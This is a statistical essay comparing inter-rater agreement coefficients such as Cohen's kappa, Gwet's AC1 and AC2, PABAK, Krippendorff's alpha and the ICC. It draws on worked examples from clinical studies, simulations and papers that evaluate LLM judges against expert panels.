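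Long checklists cause a similar problem. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, give an example in which three annotators checked four sentences for 31 types of bias and never used 20 of the types. AC1 is 0.90 with the full list and 0.65 without the unused types, whereas a coefficient with Fleiss' chance term is 0.23 in both cases. Menzner and Leidner consider the full list appropriate if the annotators thought about all 31 types, which seems fair. Still, the designer of a rubric could raise its AC1 by adding criteria that no response would fail.

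### PABAK and specific agreement

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed PABAK in 1993. Its chance term is always 0.5 for two categories, so

PABAK = 2 × raw agreement − 1.

Holley and Guilford had published the same formula in 1964 under the name G-index. Despite its name, PABAK for two categories is raw agreement on a different scale, so it adds no information once raw agreement is known. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether models' answers were correct. Their mean raw agreement was 84.1% and their mean PABAK was 0.682, which is 2 × 0.841 − 1.

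The same fact weakens some of the evidence for AC1. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared coefficients on a million two-by-two tables, using the G-index as the benchmark, and found that AC1 estimated agreement well and kappa poorly. The comparison therefore shows that AC1 stays close to raw agreement, but not that raw agreement is the right thing to measure.

Gwet objects that PABAK's fixed chance term of 0.5 often allows for more guessing than the data suggest. For the 1,000 good responses, PABAK is 0.81 and the true coefficient is 0.895.

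Specific agreement treats the two categories separately. If both raters pass a items, both fail d items, and they split on b + c items, then

- positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)
- negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c)

Negative agreement is the probability that, if one rater fails an item, the other does too. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) traces the idea to a 1945 paper by Dice and recommends it to doctors. In an example constructed from a published study, two rheumatologists look at 46 pairs of X-rays and decide whether joint damage has progressed. Both see progression in 33 cases, neither sees it in five, and they split on eight. Raw agreement is 0.83 and kappa is 0.45. Positive agreement is 0.89 but negative agreement is only 0.56. The negative agreement figure is much more useful to a doctor than kappa, because it means that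 a rheumatologist who sees no progression should expect a colleague to disagree almost half the time.

Specific agreement isn't corrected for chance. If two raters each choose a category at random with probability p, their specific agreement on it will be about p, so it is natural to compare specific agreement with the category's base rate. The rheumatologists' negative agreement was 0.56, and the base rate of the negative category was 0.20. Subtracting the base rate from specific agreement and dividing the result by one minus the base rate gives Scott's pi, which is the same for both categories. Here pi is (0.556 − 0.196) / (1 − 0.196) = 0.45. Pi therefore corrects both specific agreements for chance, but readers also need the base rate to recover either one from it.

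### Gwet's 125 cases

In Gwet's table, two raters decide whether each of 125 people has some trait, giving counts of 118/5/2/0. The pooled base rate of yes is (123 + 120) / 250, or 0.972.

| Measure | Chance agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | none | 0.944 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.945 | −0.02 |
| Scott's pi | 0.946 | −0.03 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.945 | −0.02 |
| PABAK | 0.500 | 0.89 |
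| AC1 | 0.054 | 0.94 |
| Positive agreement | none | 0.97 |
| Negative agreement | none | 0 |

Gwet argues that AC1 and the G-index fit the data and that the values of kappa and pi would be "difficult to justify". But the raters never agreed on a negative case. Rater A rated two people negative, and rater B rated five others negative.

This is the lowest agreement possible for two raters with these totals. Agreement would be highest if B's five negatives included both of A's. Raw agreement would then be 0.976, kappa 0.56 and AC1 0.97. From the lowest possible agreement to the highest, kappa changes by 0.58 and AC1 by only 0.03.

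As in the 90/5/5/0 table, the lack of overlap is only weak evidence about the raters' skill, because it would have had a 92% chance of occurring even if A had picked two people at random. An AC1 of 0.94 is a reasonable guide to how often a second rater would give the same verdict, but it provides almost no information about whether these raters could pick out the people without the trait.

### Vach and Gerke's objections

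In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke (2023) point out that AC1's chance term, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that two raters disagree if they judge independently with the same base rate p. AC1 therefore subtracts expected disagreement from observed agreement, which they find counterintuitive. In the table of 125 people, AC1's chance term is 0.054, which is one minus Scott's chance term of 0.946.

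Krippendorff had made much the same complaint in 2016. Feng and Zhao reply that 2p(1 − p) is also 1/2 times 4p(1 − p), the product of Gwet's two probabilities, which means the same expression can have two interpretations. This seems right, so the algebra alone doesn't refute AC1, but AC1's consequences are harder to accept.

One consequence is that, for a given level of raw agreement, AC1 rises as the base rate becomes more extreme.

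| Counts | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Positive agreement | Negative agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45/5/5/45 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 85/5/5/5 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 90/5/5/0 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0 |

AC1 is highest for the two raters who never agree that a response is bad. Hoek and Scholman, who are otherwise fairly sympathetic to AC1, found the same pattern in their own examples and say it "can be considered counter-intuitive".

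Vach and Gerke also consider the lowest possible agreement. If two raters each give 90% positive ratings, their negative ratings can cover at most 20% of the items, so they must agree on at least 80%. At 80% agreement, kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is still (0.80 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.76. With 95% positive ratings, the lowest possible agreement is the case in the bottom row of the table, where AC1 is 0.89.

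Their most serious objection is that AC1 can be high when the two raters' verdicts are unrelated. If two people each pass 95% of responses at random, average raw agreement is 0.905 and AC1 is (0.905 − 0.095) / 0.905, or about 0.90. PABAK is 0.81 and kappa is 0. Menzner and Leidner found the same in simulated data with a base rate of 80%, where independent raters got an average AC1 of 0.53 and a PABAK of 0.36. They don't regard this as a failure, since zero means something different in each coefficient. They are right about zero, but most readers of a "chance-corrected" coefficient will surely expect raters who ignore the responses to score about zero.

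### When the coin-flip assumption is plausible

The best defence of AC1 starts from how experts classify cases. AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook, quotes a 1981 paper on diagnosis by Grove and colleagues, which says that clinicians classify textbook cases with little or no error and may guess on the others. Kappa's chance term does not distinguish matches on textbook cases from lucky matches. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* quotes a reply from Kraemer and colleagues that high reliability is very hard to achieve when the subjects are all alike. This is correct, but it does not matter to a researcher who only wants to know whether two clinicians gave the same verdicts.

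On this view, AC1 should rise as ratings become one-sided, because raters who often decided by tossing a fair coin would not have passed nearly everything. Feng and Zhao add that in Feng's earlier work, AC1's chance term, unlike alpha's, rose with the difficulty of the task.

AC1 can also be defended against the example of the two people who don't read the responses, because nobody in Gwet's model behaves like them. If two raters in his model guessed on every item, they would each pass about half of the items, and AC1 would be about zero. But by Gwet's own definition, the true coefficient for the two people who don't read is 0, because none of their matches come from knowledge. Their AC1 is 0.90, the same as for two experts who toss a coin on 10% of good responses. AC1 measures agreement under the assumption that the raters know what they are doing, so it can't be evidence that they do.

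The assumption is most plausible for narrow, factual checks, such as whether a response gives the correct dose of a drug. An expert will usually know, and one who has no idea might well choose either answer. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, used AC1 to compare LLM judges with physicians on single rubric criteria. It says it chose AC1 because it is more stable than kappa when ratings are skewed, but stability is a doubtful advantage in a coefficient that can vary so little. A better reason is its observation that most responses clearly satisfy or clearly violate each criterion, since Gwet's model requires clear-cut cases.

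AC1 is not very sensitive to whether the raters find the same items hard. If both toss a coin on the same 10% of a set of good responses, the true coefficient is 0.90/0.95 = 0.947 and AC1 is 0.945. Aickin's alpha (1990), which is unrelated to Krippendorff's, estimates the share of all items on which the raters agree for good reason, which is 0.90 here. According to AgreeStat's chapter, AC1 reaches 1 whenever the raters never disagree, even if they guessed on some items, while Aickin's alpha reaches 1 only if there are no hard items.

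Whether raters guess with a fair coin matters far more. An expert who is unsure about a long answer may pass it because she can't point to a definite error. Grove and colleagues describe the guessing behind kappa as flips of a biased coin, weighted by each rater's own base rate, which seems closer to how people judge chatbot responses. Suppose all the responses are good, and each expert is certain about a random half of them and guesses on the rest, passing 95% of those. The experts agree on 95% of all responses. On 70% of all responses, they agree while at least one of them is guessing, but AC1's estimate of chance agreement is only 5%. AC1 is therefore 0.95, while the true coefficient is 0.84.

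Gwet's model also equates certainty with being right, so AC1, like kappa and alpha, counts a shared mistake as real agreement.

### How AC1 acquired kappa's labels

AC1 became more popular after a small psychiatric study that Gwet co-authored. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) had pairs of raters, mostly psychiatrists, assess patients at a hospital in Thailand for 12 personality disorders. They analyzed four pairs, which assessed 19, 16, 10 and 8 patients. Kappa ranged from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.82, while AC1 ranged from 0.75 to 1 with a mean of 0.95.

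Kappa and AC1 differed most where the raters made very few diagnoses. One pair of raters saw 19 patients. Both raters diagnosed antisocial personality disorder in one patient, and each also diagnosed it in one patient where the other did not. They agreed on 89% of patients, but kappa is 0.44, AC1 is 0.87, and specific agreement on the diagnosis is 0.50. In the pair with eight patients, one rater diagnosed avoidant personality disorder once and the other never did, so kappa is 0 and AC1 is 0.86.

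Wongpakaran and colleagues concluded that AC1 was superior, largely because it stayed close to the percentage of agreement and changed little with prevalence. These are strange criteria for a coefficient meant to correct that percentage, since the uncorrected percentage would meet them perfectly.

They also applied Landis and Koch's labels to both coefficients. For schizoid personality disorder in one pair of raters, a kappa of 0.57 counted as "moderate" and an AC1 of about 0.75 as "substantial". For the antisocial diagnosis, switching from kappa to AC1 changes the label from "moderate" to "almost perfect" for the same ratings.

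Wongpakaran and colleagues found only two articles that mentioned using AC1 when they searched the medical database PubMed in 2013. Citations of their own paper rose from two in 2013 to 107 in 2021, by Vach and Gerke's count, and many other authors followed them in using the labels. In *Monitoring Covid-19 on social media using a novel triage and diagnosis approach* (2021), three doctors judged social media posts. The study added AC1 because of the kappa paradox and described values of 0.53 and 0.55 as "moderate" and 0.72 as "substantial". *A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire*, which checked data in a Norwegian register of tonsil surgery, used the same labels for kappa and AC1 and relied on AC1 and raw agreement when the two coefficients conflicted.

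Landis and Koch's cut-offs were arbitrary, but people who use kappa have decades of experience with them. AgreeStat, in another chapter of Gwet's handbook, says this experience is the usual basis for judging whether a kappa is good. That experience doesn't carry over to AC1, which has a different zero and is almost always higher than kappa when the raters' base rates are similar. Once the pooled base rate reaches 92%, AC1 is above 0.81, which the cut-offs label "almost perfect", even if the two raters never fail the same response. Vach and Gerke object to pressing researchers to switch to AC1 and then apply the old labels, which they call "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

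Gwet's own approach to labels is more careful but doesn't solve this problem. AgreeStat's *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients* argues that a coefficient's label should reflect both its size and how precisely the study estimated it. The irrCAC documentation on CRAN therefore calls an AC1 of 0.775 "moderate" rather than "substantial", because its standard error is 0.143. This guards against overconfidence in small samples. With enough responses, however, the agreement between two people who each pass 95% of them at random would still be labeled "almost perfect", because the estimate would be very precise.

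Hoek and Scholman suggest slightly stricter thresholds for AC1 than for kappa. No single threshold can work, because the lowest possible AC1 for two raters rises with the base rate, from 0.76 at 90% to 0.89 at 95% and 0.98 at 99%. Their advice to publish the full table of counts is better, since readers can see from 118/5/2/0 that the raters never both chose the negative category.

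## Ratings on scales with several points

Many expert panels score responses from 1 to 5 instead of passing or failing them. An unweighted coefficient treats a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement, the same as a 1 and a 5. Weighted coefficients give partial credit for near misses, which is usually sensible. But partial credit does not remove the kappa paradox, and it can bring AC2 close to 1 when raters agree only that the responses belong at the top of the scale.

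### Linear and quadratic weights

A weight is the credit for a pair of scores, from 1 for an exact match to 0 for opposite ends of the scale. On a scale with q points, the usual weights for scores i and j are

- linear weight = 1 − |i − j| / (q − 1)
- quadratic weight = 1 − (i − j)² / (q − 1)²

| Distance on a five-point scale | Linear weight | Quadratic weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.9375 |
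| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Weighted kappa uses the same formula as ordinary kappa, but observed agreement is the average weight over all items, and chance agreement is the average weight expected from two independent raters with the same base rates. Suppose the two raters with counts of 85/5/5/5 had used a five-point scale, giving a 5 instead of a pass and a 4 instead of a fail. With quadratic weights, each mismatch would lower the item's weight by only 0.0625.

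- Observed agreement is 1 − 0.10 × 0.0625 = 0.99375.
- Chance agreement is 1 − 0.18 × 0.0625 = 0.98875.
- Weighted kappa is 0.005 / 0.01125 = 0.44, exactly as before.

Partial credit raises observed and chance agreement together, so it makes no difference to kappa when the raters use only two scores. An equivalent formula shows why the length of the scale doesn't matter either:

quadratic-weighted kappa = 2 × covariance / (A's variance + B's variance + squared difference between their means)

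Quadratically weighted kappa depends on the scores the raters gave, not on the number of points on the scale. If two raters' scores have the same mean and variance, it equals the ordinary correlation between them. If one rater is stricter, kappa falls but the correlation does not.

For Krippendorff's alpha, the analyst chooses how to measure the distance between two scores. The interval version squares the numerical difference, which makes it very similar to quadratic-weighted kappa. The ordinal version counts the ratings between the two scores, plus half of the ratings at each of the two scores, and squares the total. Suppose a panel gives 60 fives, 35 fours and 5 threes. Before squaring, the distance from 4 to 5 is (35 + 60)/2 = 47.5 and the distance from 3 to 4 is (5 + 35)/2 = 20. After squaring, a split between 4 and 5 counts more than five times as much as a split between 3 and 4. Ordinal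 alpha therefore heavily penalizes the most common disagreement when ratings cluster at the top of the scale.

### The ICC and restricted range

In its simplest form, the intraclass correlation is

ICC = item variance / (item variance + error variance)

Item variance measures how much the items' true scores differ, and error variance measures how far individual ratings scatter around those scores. Suppose the error variance is always 0.25, so a rating is typically half a point off.

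| Item variance | Error variance | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The raters are equally precise in all three rows. In the bottom row, though, the standard deviation of the items is only 0.22 points, less than half of the typical rating error, so one expert's scores are a poor guide to which responses are better. The ICC of 0.17 is correct about that. It would be a mistake to conclude that these experts are worse raters than the ones in the top row. (At a real ceiling, the ICC may fall less steeply, because nobody can give more than 5 and the errors shrink too.)

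The absolute-agreement version of the ICC adds a third term to the denominator, for differences in how strict the raters are. The two doctors from the earlier example rank the responses in the same order, but one always scores a point lower. The variance between these two raters is 0.5, so if the item variance is 1.0, the ICC for absolute agreement is 1/(1.0 + 0.5) = 0.67. The consistency version ignores strictness, so it is 1.

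Fleiss and Cohen showed in 1973 that quadratic-weighted kappa is nearly identical to the ICC for absolute agreement, so it falls with a restricted range for the same reason. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena give an example in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*. One rater scores three essays 1, 2 and 3, the other scores them 2, 1 and 3, and kappa is 0.50. If both raters give the last essay a 4 instead of a 3, kappa rises to nearly 0.79, because the essay they agree on is now further in score from the other two. Doewes and colleagues attribute the rise to the rating scale, but a longer scale would have no effect by itself.

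Another example in the paper has 1,000 essays. Both raters give a 9 to 995 of them, and they agree on one of the other five. Raw agreement is 99.6% (the paper gives 99.8%), but quadratic-weighted kappa is only about 0.49. Developers of essay-scoring software often require a kappa of at least 0.70, so whether they reject the software would depend on five essays out of 1,000.

### How AC2 depends on the declared scale

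AC2 uses the same weighted observed agreement as kappa. Real Statistics, a website on statistics in Excel, gives its chance term as

chance agreement = T × Σp(1 − p) / (q(q − 1))

where T is the sum of the weights for all q × q pairs of categories and p is the base rate of each category. For exact matches only, T equals q and the formula becomes AC1's. Like AC1, and unlike weighted kappa, AC2 therefore changes when the analyst declares categories that nobody used.

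Take two raters who score every response 4 or 5 by tossing a coin. They match on half the responses and differ by one point on the rest. With quadratic weights on a five-point scale:

1. Observed agreement is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9375 = 0.96875.
2. For kappa, chance agreement is also 0.96875, so kappa is 0.
3. For AC2, the 25 weights add up to 18.75 and Σp(1 − p) is 0.5, so chance agreement is 18.75 × 0.5 / 20 = 0.46875.
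4. AC2 is (0.96875 − 0.46875) / (1 − 0.46875) = 0.94.

The chance term in step 3 is the product of two quantities, and both are too low for these raters. The first is 18.75/25, or 0.75, the weighted agreement that two people would reach by picking among all five scores at random. These raters guess only 4 or 5, so their guesses are never more than a point apart. The second is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, AC2's estimate of how often guessing occurs, but these raters guess on every response.

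If the analyst declares 4 and 5 as the only categories, a one-point difference becomes the largest possible disagreement and its weight drops to 0. Observed and chance agreement are then both 0.5, and AC2 is 0. The following table uses the same ratings in every row except the last, where the raters toss a coin between 9 and 10.

| Declared categories | AC1 | AC2, linear weights | AC2, quadratic weights |
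|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 2 to 5 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

This is a practical problem because software may set the categories without the analyst noticing. *Package {irrCAC}* (Gwet, 2026) strongly advises users to list any categories that the raters left unused. Otherwise, the calculation covers only the categories that appear in the data. Two researchers using the same coefficient on the same ratings could therefore get 0.94 and 0.

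Letting the data determine the categories is the worse option, because an extra disagreement can then greatly increase the measured agreement. Suppose the two coin-tossers rate 100 responses, and one of them gives a single 1 where the other gives a 5. The categories are now 1, 4 and 5, so the lower end of the scale is 1 again, and AC2 rises from 0 to 0.92. Kappa stays close to zero.

The full scale is the better choice, since the researcher fixes it before seeing any ratings and the experts could have used all of it. But it gives the right chance term only if an expert who doesn't know what to write is as likely to choose 1 as 5. An expert who can't decide about a fluent answer is more likely to hesitate between 4 and 5, and no choice of categories corrects for that.

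### Three panels with a narrow range of scores

*ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,180 multiple-choice questions about why chemical effects occur. Eight chemists, a larger panel than most, rated the quality of 600 questions on four five-point scales. Chen and colleagues chose AC2 with quadratic weights because most ratings were near the top, and they declared all five categories. The chemists' average AC2 was 0.913, and Chen and colleagues conclude from this that the chemists applied the rubric consistently.

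The chemists' ratings for the quality of the wrong answer options had a mean of 4.50 and an AC2 of 0.909, but this AC2 is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because random ratings can produce a similar value. Eight people who didn't read the questions and gave a 5 with a probability of 55%, a 4 with 40% and a 3 with 5% would have a mean of 4.50 and an AC2 of about 0.91. If they instead tossed a coin to choose between 4 and 5, they would have the same mean and a higher AC2. The chemists clearly did read the questions, since they answered 73% of them correctly before seeing the source papers, but their AC2 can't show that they agreed on which questions were better.

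The range was narrow partly by design. An LLM judge had scored 1,264 candidate questions and removed those that averaged below 4.0, and the 600 questions came from the rest. Chen and colleagues also had the experts rate 60 of the rejected questions without knowing the judge's decision, which is a much better test of whether the experts could tell good questions from bad. The experts' mean score across the four scales was 3.68 for these questions and 4.53 for the accepted ones. On whether a question requires the picture of the molecule, the means were 2.70 and 4.75. So the experts as a group could tell clearly bad questions from good ones, but it is still unclear whether individual experts agreed about the differences among the accepted questions.

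AC2 between the experts and the judge was similarly high, averaging 0.919. It was 0.861 for ratings of the need for the picture, although the judge's scores there were off by an average of 0.785 points. Most readers would probably not guess that an AC2 of 0.86 allows errors that large.

*From Judgments to Issues* tested a system that uses a language model to extract legal issues from Italian tax judgments. Two experts with PhDs in tax law scored the output for 28 issues from 20 judgments on nine five-point scales. The study used AC2 as its main coefficient but also published weighted kappas, so readers can compare the two.

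| Scale | Exact agreement | Within one point | Quadratic-weighted kappa | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality of the issue | 64.3% | 92.9% | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Legal language | 89.3% | 100% | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Correctness of the summary | 85.7% | 96.4% | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Form of the summary | 78.6% | 100% | −0.11 | 0.98 |
| Completeness of the summary | 85.7% | 92.9% | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 100% | 100% | undefined | 1.00 |

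The scores for the form of the summary show how little AC2 can depend on shared judgment. The two experts' mean scores over 28 summaries were 4.86 and 4.93, so one took off four points in total and the other took off two. They disagreed on exactly six summaries, by one point each time. One expert must therefore have given four 4s and the other two 4s, all to different summaries. AC2 is 0.98 even though the experts never marked down the same summary.

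If both of the second expert's 4s had been among the four items that the first expert scored 4, the most overlap their totals allow, kappa would be 0.63 and AC2 would be 0.99. That AC2 is only about 0.01 higher than with no overlap. With the actual ratings, AC2 would be 0.74 if the study had declared only the two scores that the experts used.

*From Judgments to Issues* describes AC2 as representing agreement more faithfully than kappa. That is reasonable for measuring how close the two experts' scores were. As in the 90/5/5/0 table, the lack of overlap is only weak evidence against the experts, since random choices would produce it 73% of the time. But the study's conclusion that the experts "converge on a shared expert evaluation" of the output holds only for its overall level. They agreed that the summaries were nearly perfect in form, but the data contain almost no information on whether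 they would recognize the same flaws.

Generality shows the opposite pattern. It has the lowest AC2 of the nine scales but the second-highest kappa, 0.48. One expert was stricter than the other, with a mean score of 4.32 compared with 4.75. The correlation between their scores, which ignores strictness, was 0.63. The experts disagreed more often about generality than about form, but they ranked the issues much more similarly on generality. A researcher who used AC2 to decide which part of the rubric needed work would choose generality rather than the form of the summary.

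Ratings can have a restricted range without clustering at the top of the scale. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) used LLM judges to predict how experts rate simulated conversations by medical and teaching students. Most of the experts' ratings were 3 or 4 on a five-point scale. In a set of conversations about vaccination, four experts rated the same five sessions and two of them rated a sixth, which gives 31 pairs of ratings. The two ratings matched exactly in 42% of pairs and were within one point in 94%, but ordinal alpha was only 0.24.

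Hallmen and André attribute the low alpha to the narrow range of the six sessions. The 94% agreement within one point shows little on its own, since two people choosing between 3 and 4 at random would always be within one point of each other. They would also match exactly half the time, more often than these experts did.

The study's other panel partly supports this explanation. Four school counseling experts each rated 24 parent-teacher conversations for overall helpfulness. Exact agreement was 47% and agreement within one point was 97%, both only slightly higher than for the vaccination sessions, but alpha was 0.52 and the ICC for a single rating was 0.53. A wider spread of quality among the 24 conversations would explain why alpha more than doubled while raw agreement hardly changed. However, the two panels also used different questions, and an alpha from six sessions is very imprecise.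 The six vaccination sessions therefore can't settle how reliable the experts who rated them are, or by how much, if at all, 0.24 understates that reliability.

### Is AC2 the better choice for skewed ratings?

Several recent studies assume this. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, describes the chance term in AC1 and AC2 as more stable when categories are imbalanced. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) prefers AC2 to weighted kappa and alpha because it avoids the paradox, and calls it the standard for ordinal clinical ratings. *PrivDev* (2026) uses raw agreement, AC1 and AC2, but not alpha, to decide whether its ratings pass a reliability check.

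Chen and colleagues cite *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that AC2 is stable when ratings are skewed. Pradhan and colleagues compared six LLM judges with humans who rated, on a four-point scale, how relevant legal documents were to a search. They concluded that alpha can be misleading for skewed ratings and recommended using AC2 together with rank correlations to choose a judge.

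| LLM judge | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | AC2, linear | AC2, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

These results don't support the recommendation. GPT-4o ranks first on every measure in the study, so a researcher who used alpha would have chosen the same judge. The results also show little sign of the paradox. Alpha is higher than AC2 with linear weights for five of the six judges, and never more than 0.21 below AC2 with quadratic weights. By contrast, kappa and AC2 were 1.09 apart for the form of the Italian summaries, where the ratings were one-sided. Pradhan and colleagues found extreme skew in their ratings of hallucinations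 (statements that a model made up), but they compared the coefficients on search relevance.

The study's mathematical explanation is also wrong. According to its appendix, AC2 remains stable because it divides by a quantity proportional to 1 − Σp², where p is the base rate of each category. That quantity is the denominator of Scott's pi and, almost exactly, of alpha for unordered categories. It shrinks towards zero when one category dominates, and is 0.18 if 90% of ratings fall in one category and 10% in another. AC2 is stable under skew because it subtracts little for chance agreement, which keeps its denominator large. On a four-point scale with quadratic weights, its denominator is 0.83 for the same split and approaches 1 as ratings concentrate in one category.

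For its most skewed criteria, *Exposía* (2026), a study of students' research proposals and the feedback on them, relies on raw agreement with quadratic weights and no correction for chance, which is another stable measure. The two coin-tossers would score 0.97 on it, so it is no better than AC2 at revealing whether raters recognize the same flaws. But readers are less likely to mistake an uncorrected figure for evidence that the experts did better than chance.

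When raters use more of the scale, the choice between weighted kappa and AC2 can matter very little. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two sets of scores for how easy models are to access and deploy never differed by more than one point, and quadratic-weighted kappa and AC2 were both 0.912. The coefficients diverge when the ratings cluster on a small part of the scale, which is when researchers are most likely to use AC2.

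Like AC1, AC2 can show that two experts' ratings are usually close, provided the study states how many points the scale has, but not that the experts can tell better responses from worse ones. For the form of the Italian summaries, for example, the experts' real scores give an AC2 of 0.984, and shuffling each expert's scores among the items would give an average of 0.985.

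## Simulations and controlled experiments

Data from real panels can't settle whether kappa or AC1 is closer to the truth, because nobody can see which agreements happened by chance. In a simulation, the designer decides when each rater guesses, and in an experiment with known answers, the raters' mistakes are at least visible. In most such tests, AC1 or raw agreement has done better than kappa. But each designer first had to decide what value a coefficient should have, and much of kappa's poor performance comes from that decision.

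### Gwet's simulation

Gwet simulated two raters who judge 20, 60, 80 or 100 items, with a true base rate of 95%. As in the model behind AC1, a rater either knows the right category or tosses a fair coin. In one set of runs, both raters tossed a coin on 5% of items; in another, one did so on 20% and the other on 5%. Gwet drew 500 samples for each combination and compared the average coefficients with the model's true value, the rate of agreement after discarding matches that occurred by chance.

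Kappa was too low by 32% to 60%, Scott's pi by 33% to 63%, and PABAK by 4% to 12%. AC1 was at most about 2% too low.

Vach and Gerke object that this isn't bias in the usual statistical sense. Statisticians normally compare an estimate with the value the same formula would give with unlimited data, and that value differs between kappa and AC1. Gwet instead compared both with a single true value based on the reasoning behind AC1, so Vach and Gerke find it "in no way surprising" that AC1 came closer.

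Gwet's own formulas support the objection, because they also give the value that each coefficient would reach with unlimited data.

| | Both guess on 5% of items | One guesses on 20%, the other on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Gwet's true value | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Kappa, unlimited data | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Kappa, average for 100 items | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| AC1, unlimited data | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AC1, average for 100 items | 0.94 | 0.85 |

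With 100 items, kappa was close to its long-run value. Nearly all of its "bias" is the gap between 0.64 and 0.95, or between 0.38 and 0.86. More data would not close that gap, and the simulation was hardly needed to show this.

Its results on variance are more useful because they compare each coefficient only with its own average. With 20 items, kappa's variance was 0.150, but the usual formula gave an average estimate of 0.031, about a fifth of the actual value. With 100 items, the variance was 0.025 and the average estimate was 0.024.

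The formula fails in small samples because so few items receive a fail. It gives a variance of zero whenever the raters never disagree (a kappa of 1) or only one of them fails anything (a kappa of 0). In Gwet's model, more than half of 20-item samples have either no disagreements or one rater who passes everything. When both raters passed every item, which should happen in about 13% of 20-item samples, Gwet's adjustment for undefined values set kappa to 1. This probably explains why kappa's bias looked smaller with 20 items (32%) than with 60 (39%).

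AC1 also varied much less than kappa from sample to sample. With 100 items, its standard deviation was about 0.03, compared with 0.16 for kappa. A coefficient that always equaled 0.9 would have no spread but would be useless, so a fairer comparison is how well each coefficient separates the two pairs of raters in the table. If the spread for the better pair applies to both, their long-run AC1 values are about 3.5 standard deviations apart, and their kappas only 1.7. AC1 therefore distinguishes careful raters from careless ones better than kappa does here, whatever the true value is. PABAK, and therefore raw agreement, distinguishes them as well as AC1 does.

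### An experiment with bars of known length

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) used human raters instead of simulated ones in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*. More than 300 volunteers in 53 cities judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers grouped the volunteers' answers into 9,950 pairs and drew from these repeatedly to build 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each.

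The sessions varied in three ways:

- The number of categories was two, four, six or eight.
- The right answers were split 50–50, 75–25 or 99–1.
- The longest bar exceeded the second longest by one to eight pixels, which set the difficulty.

Each of the 96 combinations had four sessions. The extra categories were much shorter bars that people rarely chose.

Zhao and colleagues assumed that anyone who guessed would choose between the two longest bars. Under that assumption, two people who both guess are as likely to match on the wrong bar as on the right one. The researchers know the lengths, so they can count the wrong matches and double the total to estimate agreement by chance. They subtract this from raw agreement to get what the study calls true reliability.

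| Coefficient | Average value | Average error | Share of variance in true reliability explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reliability | 0.56 | | |
| Raw agreement | 0.69 | 0.13 | 84% |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 72% |
| Bennett's S (same as PABAK) | 0.56 | 0.10 | 69% |
| Perreault and Leigh's index (square root of S) | 0.73 | 0.18 | 60% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.24 | 0.32 | 31% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.24 | 0.32 | 31% |
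| Scott's pi | 0.24 | 0.33 | 31% |

Kappa averaged 0.37 when the right answers were split evenly and 0.04 when 99% were in one category, although true reliability was about 0.55 in both cases. Kappa's chance term also moved in the wrong direction, falling from 0.63 on the easiest task to 0.51 on the hardest, while lucky agreement rose from 0.02 to 0.38. AC1's chance term barely changed, rising from 0.15 to 0.19. Zhao and colleagues conclude that future coefficients should estimate chance agreement from task difficulty.

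The ranking looks less damaging to kappa because the study's "true reliability" is accuracy on a different scale. Raw agreement consists of right matches and wrong matches. Subtracting twice the wrong matches leaves right matches minus wrong matches, which with two categories always equals the sum of the two raters' accuracies minus one. With more categories, this is slightly inexact because of the few answers on short bars. True reliability was 0.14 on the hardest task, so people were right about 57% of the time, and 0.82 on the easiest, or about 91%.

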